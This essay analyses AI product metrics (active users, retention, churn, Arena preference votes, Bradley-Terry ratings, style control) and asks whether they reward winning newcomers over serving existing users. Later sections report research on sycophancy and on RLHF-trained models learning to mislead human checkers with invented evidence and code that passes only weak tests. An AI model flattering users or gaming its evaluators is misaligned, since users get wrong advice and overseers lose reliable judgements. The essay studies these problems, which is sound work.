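# Whether AI deployment metrics reward winning new users over serving existing ones well

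## What AI companies measure and what users gain

Deployment metrics are the figures a company uses to judge an AI product that already has users. For a chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, they include sign-ups, active users, votes between pairs of answers, public rankings and the results of short experiments. Companies use these figures to choose which version of a model to release, and some feed directly into training, so an error in a metric can affect how the product behaves.

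Critics suspect that AI deployment metrics favour winning a new user over serving an existing one well. This suspicion combines two charges: that the metrics may give more weight to a newcomer than to someone who has used the product for two years, and that they may give more weight to a user's first judgement of an answer than to how things turned out. The charges are easy to confuse because newcomers have only first judgements to give, but the second also applies to existing users, who read each new answer for the first time and may like one that turns out to be wrong.

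### From sign-up to departure

Suppose a bookkeeper opens an account in March because a client has asked her about the tax on a van. Her sign-up adds one to the month's count of new accounts. It also places her in the March cohort, which is everyone who started that month and whom the company can follow as a group over time. Her tenure, the length of time she has used the product, starts at zero.

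An active user is a person who has used the product at least once in a given day, week or month, even if only to ask one question. Someone who opens the app on only one day in March counts once in the monthly figure, in one of the weekly figures and in one of the 31 daily ones. The headline of BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) doesn't specify the period. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record highs for both weekly and daily active users.

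When a tax preparer asks an AI assistant for a figure, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons appear below the answer. Occasionally the assistant shows her two answers to the same question and records which one she prefers as a preference vote. The industry calls thumbs ratings, preference votes and return visits "user signals." If she rates the answer immediately, she does so before entering the figure in her client's tax return.

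Retention is the share of people who started using a product in a given period and are still using it a stated time later. If 1,000 people joined in March and 400 of them are still using the assistant four weeks after joining, four-week retention for that cohort is 40%.

Subscriber counts need to be defined as carefully as active-user counts. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, relays OpenAI's figures of more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one subscriber for every twelve weekly users. In February the company had reported more than 50 million subscribers, but that figure covered only consumer plans, while the new one includes business plans. The paid base therefore grew by less than the two totals suggest.

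In September she cancels her subscription and counts toward that month's churn, the share of existing users who stop using the product or stop paying for it. If she still uses the free version each week, she counts as both a churned subscriber and a weekly active user. The cancellation looks the same in the records whether she disliked the price, a rival offered something better, the client sold the van, or the tax office told her that the answer in March was wrong.

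Business customers track similar measures for their own staff. OpenAI Academy's *Measuring impact and ROI* (2025) advises them to start with adoption figures, such as active users, frequency of use and number of messages, alongside internal surveys and use cases.

### From a vote to a rating

The best-known collection of preference votes comes from Arena, a company that publicly ranks AI models and was formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie, calls both bad, or keeps chatting until one model is the clear winner. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official ranking.

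Suppose models A and B meet 100 times and A gets 64 of the votes. Its win rate against B is 64%. The trouble with a win rate is that it depends on the opposition: 64% against a weak model is a lesser feat than 64% against the best one. A rating deals with this by giving each model a single number, chosen so that the difference between two numbers predicts the win rate between those two models. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, written here on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings. If A has rating a and B has rating b, then

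P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Arena*, work through an example in which a model rated 1200 competes with one rated 1100. The higher-rated model's predicted share of votes is 1/(1 + 10^((1100 − 1200)/400)), or about 64%. With a 10-point lead the share would be about 51%, and with a 400-point lead about 91%. Adding 500 to every rating would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the difference between ratings.

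Running the formula backwards turns votes into ratings. With two models, the lead equals 400 × log10(w/(1 − w)), where w is the leading model's win rate, so a win rate of 0.64 gives a lead of about 100 points. With many models, a computer searches for the ratings that would make the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The formula does not account for ties, so Jiang and colleagues count each tie as half a win for each model.

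This method lets the ranking compare models that were never matched directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula implies that A would beat C about 76% of the time. This assumes that a single scale of strength accounts for everyone's choices, which may not be true of real votes. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge this and use error margins that, given enough votes, remain valid when the assumption fails.

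Arena's first rankings used the online Elo system, which adjusts both models' ratings after each vote. The ratings therefore depend on the order of the votes, which is undesirable when thousands of votes compare models that don't change. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced the switch to the Bradley-Terry model in *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

Translating a ranking back into votes shows how large the gaps between models are. The sample ranking in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its published ranking code, runs from about 1124 points for the first model to about 1061 for the tenth. By the rating formula, the first would win only about 59% of its votes against the tenth.

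### How feedback and experiments change the product

Votes are used to train models as well as to rank them, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes two stages. Developers first pool the choices of many crowdworkers, who are paid to compare pairs of answers, and use those choices to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores any piece of text. The standard training rule is again Bradley-Terry, applied to answers instead of models. The wider the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely a person should be to prefer the higher-scoring one. In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method treats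 the reward as stable, but people's preferences change with experience, as Lambert and colleagues point out. A reward model trained on what people chose at first reading will keep rewarding that choice even if the same people would choose differently a week later.

Companies combine several such rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each shapes the resulting model. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as one of these signals. OpenAI withdrew the update within days for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

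An A/B test is an experiment on the live product. The company gives a new version to a randomly chosen group of users, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the two groups on measures it chose beforehand. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything else, including how long they have used the product, so a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the version. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a full launch, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The result applies only to the outcome measured and the days the test ran. If a new version gets more thumbs-up in its first week, the company would still need a longer test with a different outcome to learn whether users are better off in the third month.

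### Sustained benefit

All these numbers are proxies for sustained benefit, which is what a user gains from an assistant over weeks or months, judged by outcomes or by the user's later opinion. For the bookkeeper, this might be correct tax returns, hours saved, or a better grasp of the rules on vehicles.

The company can see almost none of that. The tax office's letter arrives at her desk months later, and nothing connects it to a conversation in March. By then she has also asked a colleague and read the official guidance, so it's unclear how much credit or blame the assistant deserves. Nobody knows how she would have managed without it. She may also never discover an error, and then her own later view doesn't help and the two standards in the definition disagree.

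A user's absence is also ambiguous. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. That seems right, and it means that a user who got exactly what she needed and a user who gave up in disgust can leave identical records. The company said it cares more about whether people did what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, and takes their return as a sign that they find the product useful. But the company is inferring usefulness from a count of visits, and people also return for other reasons.

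Work inside a business is easier to observe because there is often a record of when a task is finished, whereas there is usually no such record when someone asks about her health or her marriage. In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar argues that seats, active users and renewals were the old measures of software and that AI calls for measuring "work accomplished". She proposes sorting results into those ready to use, those that need correction and those that a person had to step in and finish. This is clearly closer to measuring benefit, but a result counts as ready to use if it met the quality bar "as delivered", and a contract review can meet that bar and still fail in court two years later.

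### Three possible gaps

A metric can part company with sustained benefit over whose experience it counts, over when the judgement falls, or over what it records.

Metrics differ in how much weight they give new and existing users. Sign-ups count only new users. The weekly active user count includes everyone who used the product that week, so the total stays the same when a new user replaces one who left. Other metrics can favor existing users. The heaviest users dominate a count of messages, and in a pool of votes, someone who votes fifty times has fifty times the influence of someone who votes once. Crowdworkers paid to compare answers may not use the product at all.

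Most preference votes come within moments of reading. In the January 2024 Arena data that Chiang and colleagues describe, conversations averaged 1.3 turns. If people systematically judge an answer differently on first reading than they would after checking or using it, the metric has a first-impression bias. The obvious remedy is for companies to collect ratings later, after the user has acted on the answer or learned the outcome.

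Returning to a product, paying for it and liking it are all different from being better off, even when measured over a longer period. Net revenue retention, for example, is usually defined as what a company's customers from a year ago spend now, divided by what they spent then, with those who left counted as zero. Sacra, a firm that publishes data on private companies, puts Anthropic's at approximately 900% in 2026, meaning that the earlier customers now spend nine times as much. The metric excludes new customers and covers a full year, but it measures only spending.

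| Metric | Whose experience | When | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | New users only | Before any use | Opening an account |
| Weekly active users | New and existing users alike | Within the week | At least one use |
| Four-week retention | One cohort | Four weeks after starting | Still using the product |
| Churn | Existing users | On leaving | Stopping use or payment |
| Preference vote | Whoever votes | Usually right after reading | Which answer the voter liked better |
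| Delayed rating | Whoever replies to the follow-up | After acting or learning the outcome | The user's later verdict |

The gaps are independent, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. If an experiment found that people often prefer wrong answers until they check them, the problem would be that their preferences were measured too early. That would apply equally to new and long-standing users, so it wouldn't show that newcomers count for more. If a company's user total kept rising on sign-ups while half its older users left, the total would hide how existing users fare, even though each answer might hold up when checked. And a person who came back every day for a year, rated the assistant highly each time and ended the year worse off would appear as a success in retention figures and votes, without any newcomer being involved.

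## Reading user counts, retention and churn

Three things change a user total from one month to the next. New people start, people who had lapsed come back, and some of last month's users stay away. As a sum:

users this month = users last month + new users + returning users − lost users

Suppose an assistant grows from 50 million monthly users in May to 52 million in June. It may have gained 10 million new users and 2 million returning ones while losing 10 million, or gained 2 million new users and 1 million returning ones while losing 1 million. A fifth of May's users left in the first case and only 2% in the second, but the company would announce the same total.

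An outsider who also knows the number of new users can subtract the rise in the total from it to get losses net of returns, which are 8 million in the first case and zero in the second. Companies seldom publish their new users, so analysts use app downloads as a rough substitute. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* puts downloads of the ChatGPT app at 1.9 billion between October 2024 and September 2025. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the end of that period, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Some of the gap is people who tried the app and left. But downloads can count someone with a phone and a tablet twice, and they miss anyone who uses only the website.

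The trend in downloads is more useful than their number. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from a firm that estimates app use, shows that downloads of Anthropic's Claude app peaked in March 2026, while its daily users in the United States kept growing until June. By August, downloads were 57% below their peak and daily users were 12.4% below theirs. The number of users grows as long as more people join than leave, even if fewer join each month, so anyone watching only daily users would have noticed the change about three months late.

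Meta AI is the clearest published case of a chatbot growing by winning new users rather than keeping existing ones. In August 2026 it passed Google's Gemini to become the second-largest chatbot app in the United States by daily users. It gained users in a month when most rivals lost them, despite a churn rate of 53.0%. Apptopia doesn't specify the period for that rate, but if it is monthly, Meta AI has to replace more than half its users every month before it can grow. According to Apptopia's August brief, Meta AI's users spend about 9.5 minutes a day in the app, compared with 22 for ChatGPT's users.

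### Arrivals, churn and the steady state

Churn limits how large a product can get. Let A be the number of people who arrive each month, new and returning together, and let c be the monthly churn rate. A product with N users this month will have N × (1 − c) + A next month. The total stops changing when arrivals just replace losses, which happens when A = c × N. The product therefore settles at

N = A / c

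A product with 50 million users and 20% monthly churn loses 10 million users a month, so it stays the same size if 10 million arrive each month. If the company either doubles arrivals to 20 million or halves churn to 10%, the total eventually settles at 100 million.

The two routes run at different speeds. Doubling arrivals brings in an extra 10 million people in the first month. Halving churn saves only 5 million, half of those who would have left, and the gain builds up as those people stay on. Starting from 50 million, the totals in millions are:

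| Change | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double arrivals | 60 | 87 | 97 | 100 |
| Halve churn | 55 | 73 | 86 | 100 |

So a manager judged on the next two quarters has a reason to recruit new users, even where keeping existing ones would raise the user count as much in the long run. Of the two products with 100 million users, the one with 20% monthly churn keeps the average user for five months (1/c), and a fifth of its users in any month have just arrived. The one with 10% churn keeps the average user for ten months, and a tenth have just arrived.

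Whether a product gains more from recruiting users or from keeping them depends largely on its size. Cutting monthly churn by one percentage point keeps 10,000 more people a month at a product with a million users, and 10 million more at a product with a billion. A small product can grow many times over by recruiting and gains little at first from keeping its few users, while a very large one starts to run out of people to recruit. About 83% of people who use AI have tried ChatGPT at least once, according to research cited in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, so most of its further growth has to come from people new to AI, or from losing fewer users and winning back old ones.

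The formula also assumes that everyone leaves at the same rate. Extra recruits may well leave faster, since the people with the most use for a product tend to find it first. If the second 10 million arrivals leave at 40% a month, they sustain only 25 million users, and doubling arrivals yields 75 million users instead of 100 million. OpenAI's video app Sora combined many downloads with low retention. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (2025), by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reports more than 12 million downloads and cites an estimate by the app-data firm Sensor Tower that under 8% of users remained after 30 days, compared with more than 30% for the top consumer apps. If each download were one person, fewer than a million of the first 12 million would have remained.

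### Cohort curves and survivors

A cohort curve plots the share of one cohort that is still active each month. It starts at 100%, usually drops steeply and then flattens. A mix of people who tend to leave quickly and people who tend to stay will produce this shape even if nobody changes, so the flattening doesn't by itself show that people are growing fonder of the product.

Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant in March. 600 are only trying it out, and each month 60% of those left in this group leave. The other 400 have a steady use for it, and 5% of those left in their group leave each month. 620 people remain after one month, 457 after two and 296 after six. The cohort's monthly churn falls from 38% in the first month to about 6% in the sixth, even though neither group's churn rate changes.

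Satisfaction follows the same pattern. If the triers would rate the assistant 2 out of 5 and the steady users 4, the cohort's average is 2.8 in March. By September nearly all the triers have gone and the average is 4.0. The average rises because the dissatisfied users have stopped answering, but on a chart of satisfaction by tenure it would look as if the assistant had won people over. The company can check for this by looking up how September's remaining users rated the assistant in March, which in this example was also 4. This bias matters for the charge that metrics neglect existing users, because even a company that regularly surveys its long-standing users will hear mostly from those the product already suited.

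The same caution applies to reports of deepening engagement. Apptopia found that daily users of the leading US chatbot apps fell 3.9% in August 2026, while time per user, excluding xAI's Grok, rose 6.8%. If the people who left were light users, their departure explains some of that rise. But even if they had barely opened the apps, losing them would raise the average by only about 4%. Either the people who stayed used the apps more, or many more people left than the net fall shows and new users replaced most of them.

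OpenRouter is a service through which developers reach many companies' AI models. Its usage study, *State of AI* (2026), tracks retention for each model by the month users started. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were active in month five, a far higher share than among people who started with those models later. For GPT-4o Mini, retention was strong only in the launch cohort of July 2024, and no cohort had strong retention for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick.

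According to the study, the first model to solve a hard problem for a group of users keeps them because they build their systems around it. This is plausible, but selection would produce similar curves, since developers who adopt a model in its first weeks probably have a pressing need for it. Some may also stay because switching is hard, as the study itself notes. And because each curve tracks a single model, a developer who moves from one Claude model to its successor counts as churn for the first, although Anthropic has kept the customer.

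OpenRouter counts users as retained in any month they are active, even after a gap, so its retention curves can rise. Retention for DeepSeek R1's April 2025 cohort rose around the third month. *State of AI* attributes the rise to users who tried the alternatives and came back because DeepSeek suited them better. The curve shows that users came back but not why, and a lower price would have had the same effect.

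### How ChatGPT use changes with tenure

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), part of its Signals data series, tracks a 0.1% sample of people who opened individual accounts between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Tracking stopped at the end of May, so only people who joined by about the end of November could have reached six months, and these results come from roughly the first six weeks of sign-ups.

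The doubling in tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI sorts messages into 53 categories and counts every category a person has ever used, so a person's count can never fall. Someone who tries image editing once and hates it still has that category added to their count.

Message counts can fall as well as rise, but the average depends on how people who leave are counted. OpenAI excludes people who sent nothing in their first 28 days and doesn't specify what it does with those who stopped later. Suppose two people each send 10 messages a day at first, then one goes up to 15 and the other quits. Average use falls by 25% if the quitter counts as zero, but rises by 50% if she is dropped from the sample. If OpenAI counted leavers as zeros, its reported 50% increase would be an impressive result for the whole cohort. If it dropped them, the figure describes only the people who stayed and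 doesn't show how the typical newcomer fared.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations. When OpenAI announced the results, it reported that cohorts became more active over time, and it credited better models and users' discovery of new uses. TechSpot's *OpenAI reveals how people really use ChatGPT* gives a less flattering account of the same research. Messages grew nearly sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025, but much of the recent growth came from new sign-ups. Long-term users' daily message counts often stayed flat for long periods and rose only after OpenAI launched a feature or an upgrade.

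Both accounts can be right, because a line that rises in steps also rises over time. But the steps suggest that product improvements explain much of the rise that someone reading a chart by tenure would attribute to users' experience. A person six months in is also using a product that is six months newer. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to compare new and long-standing users in the same weeks, before and after a release. If both groups jump together, the release caused the rise.

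### The missed billion and the lost subscribers

OpenAI aimed to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It missed that target and its goals for new users, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Journal also reported that subscriber churn remained a challenge, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In late July, ChatGPT was still approaching one billion, seven months behind schedule, PYMNTS reported, citing The Information. By the start of August, OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users, according to an AFP story in The Express Tribune.

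Neglect of existing users may explain part of this. The Information blamed slower growth in autumn 2025 on a backlash against the GPT-5 model and on competition. A backlash suggests that existing users left, but a competitor could have either taken existing users or reached new ones first. The missed recruitment goals suggest that too few new users arrived as well. The reports mention "a challenge" but give no rate, so we can't apply the steady-state formula or tell how much each cause contributed. Someone who cancels a subscription may also remain a weekly user.

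People can stop using an AI product for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answers. On 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by around 295% from the previous day, according to a Sensor Tower estimate reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Without a count of uninstalls, this one-day percentage can't be converted into a number of lost users. The app still reached a billion monthly users that spring, up 62% from a year earlier.

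Percentages also mislead in the other direction, by making a large app's growth look small. Over the same year, monthly app users grew by 640% for Claude, 973% for Meta AI and 62% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's 62% was about 380 million additional users, because the app started from more than 600 million.

### Duplicate accounts

Every calculation so far treats each user as one person. In December 2026, social media posts drew attention to a footnote in the paper by Chatterji and colleagues that explains how OpenAI counts users. The company identifies people who log in by their accounts and people who don't by cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that someone with two accounts can count twice, as can someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in on both a phone and a laptop. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledged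 that their user count could exceed the number of people using ChatGPT.

The dispute concerns OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. Radar Digital found no proof of manipulation and no reliable estimate of how many distinct people the figure represents. It's unclear when OpenAI began including logged-out visitors in its public totals, or whether it still counts in the way the footnote describes. That uncertainty affects comparisons over time more than it affects the total itself. If duplicates always make up the same share, the total is too high but its growth rate is correct. If a company starts to include logged-out visitors partway through, the total jumps even if no new people have started using the product.

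Duplicates inflate churn too. Someone who uses ChatGPT every week without logging in and clears their cookies each month would appear in a year's records as about twelve new users, nearly all of whom left, even though that person never stopped using it. A product with many logged-out users may therefore have higher retention than reported. Retention among logged-in users is safer to compare, but it leaves out casual users, who probably churn most.

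### What managers and investors already watch

AI companies and their investors track retention as well as new users, as is common in subscription businesses. Despite Sora's many downloads, Andreessen Horowitz judged it by its retention after 30 days. The Journal's sources treated departing subscribers as a problem inside OpenAI. Net revenue retention, which Sacra estimates for Anthropic, excludes new customers. Companies also hold cohort data that outsiders never see, so a press release full of totals is poor evidence of which metrics managers use.

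OpenAI has gone further and now ranks revenue above user counts. In a December 2026 memo, its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's guiding measure would be "time-discounted revenue". *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that he classed weekly users among the "proxy metrics" that need a second step before they become revenue. The new measure is the present value of the revenue OpenAI expects, according to *OpenAI筹备IPO* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the memo.

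In principle, this measure rewards retention. Ignoring discounting, the average subscriber on a $20 monthly plan pays $200 before leaving if monthly churn is 10%, and $400 if it is 5%. A team that halves churn therefore doubles the measured value of each new subscriber.

But the memo also gives teams a reason to favor new subscriptions over retention. Brockman told staff to plan around six months, since "two years is an eternity in AI". Over its first six months, the same subscription brings in about $94 at 10% churn and $106 at 5%, so halving churn raises revenue by only 13%. A six-month project can still produce users who stay for years, and a careful forecast would include them. But a forecast is easier to doubt than money already received, so a team that has to show results within six months will find it easier to point to new subscriptions.

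So the reply answers the claim that only new users count. A stronger complaint is that revenue changes which existing users count. OpenAI has about 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay for a subscription. Someone who has used the free version for two years adds little to a revenue forecast unless advertisers will pay to reach them, and someone who subscribed yesterday may add more.

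## Checking preference votes for first-impression bias

A preference vote is a direct judgement of an answer, unlike user counts and revenue, but three separate effects could distort it. Voters may favour an answer because it appears first or second. They may respond to features that please on a quick reading, such as length, neat formatting, a confident tone or agreement with their own views. People may also judge an assistant differently in their first session than in later ones, because the novelty wears off or they learn which answers need checking.

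"First-impression bias" can refer to the effects of order, surface features or novelty, but the human voting studies described here test only the first two. They don't compare the same people's votes in their first and tenth weeks, so they can't show whether novelty matters. They also don't separate newcomers from long-standing users, so although they bear on the timing of a judgement, they leave open whether a metric gives newcomers more weight.

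The order in which people see two answers seems to have little effect on which they prefer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human choices between pairs of answers, reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the answer people saw second. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, researchers repeated a random 10% of comparisons with the answers swapped, and human evaluators gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. Randomising the order removes most of the remaining harm. If a model gets 62.5% of votes when its answer comes second and 57.5% when it comes first, placing it second half the time gives 60%, which is what it would get if order had no effect.

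### Confidence

Surface features are harder to cancel out, because they belong to the answer itself. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects the errors people notice. They instructed several models of the time to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and hid the instruction from the raters. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, with directions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, while a separate group scored overall quality. The experiment covered 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations. The researchers then checked a subset of 300 examples themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

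| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers had the most errors of the three by the researchers' count, but the fewest by the crowdworkers'. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. But it would take a lot of bias to produce an elevenfold difference. Quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

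In another test, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Being off topic doesn't make an answer less accurate, but raters marked these answers as containing more factual errors, probably because they had already formed a low opinion of the whole answer.

### Length and formatting

In the same 2023 data, quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. That could mean that people like long answers or that long answers are better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating these explanations in *JudgmentBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks, with instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects. Practising lawyers preferred the answer that was meant to be better in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons, but that answer was also longer in 99.3%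 of them.

So the researchers reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers, who had already judged the original versions, then judged 300 of these new pairs. The excellent answer's share of votes fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent answers would have won 57% of comparisons at equal length, the midpoint of those two figures. On that assumption, length was associated with about two-thirds of their original lead over an even split. The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the fall in their win rate runs from 11 to 41 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also warn that the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis. Some of the association is probably still bias, because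 the model wrote the longer versions under the same instruction to be only good or intermediate. The size of the length difference seemed to matter less than which answer was longer. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the lengths were closest and 65.7% when they were furthest apart.

The evidence on formatting is weaker. None of these experiments varied headings and bullet points while keeping the words the same, so estimates of their effect have to come from statistical analysis of ordinary votes.

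### Agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 human choices from a dataset that Anthropic collected to train its models. They had an AI model compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more polite or more truthful, and used a regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen. No single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the features with the largest effects, but raters also favored truthful answers.

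The same researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and asked five crowdworkers about each. Without internet access, the workers chose between an answer that persuasively endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it. They tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. Because the workers had not stated the mistaken beliefs themselves, the experiment shows how well people spot a persuasive falsehood but provides little evidence of how much they enjoy hearing that they are right.

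Agreement is also often the correct response, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In Chatbot Arena, voters preferred the more agreeable answer 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both the Arena and Anthropic data, and 52% in Community Alignment.

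That is a weak preference, and much of it looks deserved, since the Arena gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims. But the gap reached 23.4 points for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So despite the modest average, Arena voters strongly favoured agreement on some of the questions where a user may most need to hear an objection. Humans cast the votes, but an AI model graded both validity and agreement. It matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test items, though the validity of a moral claim is more open to dispute than the accuracy of a date.

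Experiments in which people talk to the assistant themselves find a clearer effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected from an even split. The order of the chatbots made no detectable difference. People who chose the sycophantic one often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

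*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also reports that participants found an "objective" assistant less respectful than an ordinary one or either of two sycophantic ones. They exchanged about the same number of messages with all four, between 3.3 and 3.6 per discussion, so a company that measured only message counts would have missed the difference.

Open flattery can lower ratings, however. For *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), researchers wrote replies to personal and work conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Neutral or affirmative replies were rated higher than critical ones, but ratings mostly fell once the replies became sycophantic. A model trained to win votes would therefore probably do best with mild support that passes for tact, which is harder to detect than open flattery.

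### Training a model to win approval

A small bias in votes becomes more serious once developers train a model to win them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They trained each model by reinforcement learning from human feedback and had people judge its output before and after training.

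In one version of the experiment, the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Experienced readers (35 across all the reading tests) had three minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After the language model was trained with this reward model, readers approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, though its accuracy had barely improved. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that readers accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model built for this task, the share rose similarly, from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a programming version, ten students had ten minutes to check each program, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. That version used no votes and instead rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, which imitated the way the students checked code.

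The raters earned more for correct verdicts, and the readers used their full three minutes both times, so carelessness doesn't explain these results. Training had made the models better at defending wrong answers, with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The program-writing model produced tangled code that passed the few tests a student had time to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the resulting models misled people far less often.

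Both models had about seven billion parameters and date from 2023, so the percentages don't carry over to current assistants. The mechanism should still apply wherever developers rely on human approval because no automatic check exists.

### Style control

A ranking can correct for length and formatting without collecting any new votes. The method, called style control, adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model. In a simple version,

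log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × L + γ × F

L is +1 if A's answer is longer, −1 if it is shorter and 0 if the lengths are equal. F is defined the same way for formatting, for example by which answer has more headings and bullet points. A more detailed version would use the size of each difference. A computer estimates β, γ and all the strengths together from the recorded votes.

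If the length coefficient were β = 0.25, for example, and formatting were equal, the longer of two answers from equally strong models would win 1/(1 + e^−0.25) of the votes, or 56%. That corresponds to a gap of about 43 points on the rating scale used for arena rankings. The first and tenth models in LMArena's sample ranking were 63 points apart, so even this mild preference for length could move a wordy model several places.

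The regression can separate length from strength because a model's answers are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes when A's answer is longer and 48% when it is shorter. These figures imply a β of about 0.25 and a win rate of 54% at equal length. If A nearly always writes more than B, its win rate in the ordinary ranking will be almost 60%, and style control will lower it to 54%. The lawyers' votes in *JudgmentBench* imply a larger coefficient, about 0.56, which means the longer of two otherwise equal answers would win 64% of votes.

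Style control adjusts for an answer's length whether the extra words are padding or substance. If an answer about the van is longer because it covers an exception that the bookkeeper needs, the regression attributes part of its win to length. It also doesn't adjust for traits it doesn't measure, so a short, plain answer that is wrong can still win votes by sounding confident.

### Arena's factuality audit

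In July 2026, Arena began to measure errors directly, with an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Arena takes a random sample of "battles", its name for comparisons between two models, and extracts individual claims from each answer. It keeps claims that are objective, unambiguous and verifiable on the web, such as "the current president of the US is 82 years old", but not "the current president is doing a good job". A system of AI search agents then estimates the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these probabilities against a set of claims it has already verified.

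The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider margin makes the win stronger. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when those claims are true overall and loses when they are false. If neither answer makes any, only the vote counts. A model therefore never loses on factuality for declining to make a claim, though it may well lose the vote.

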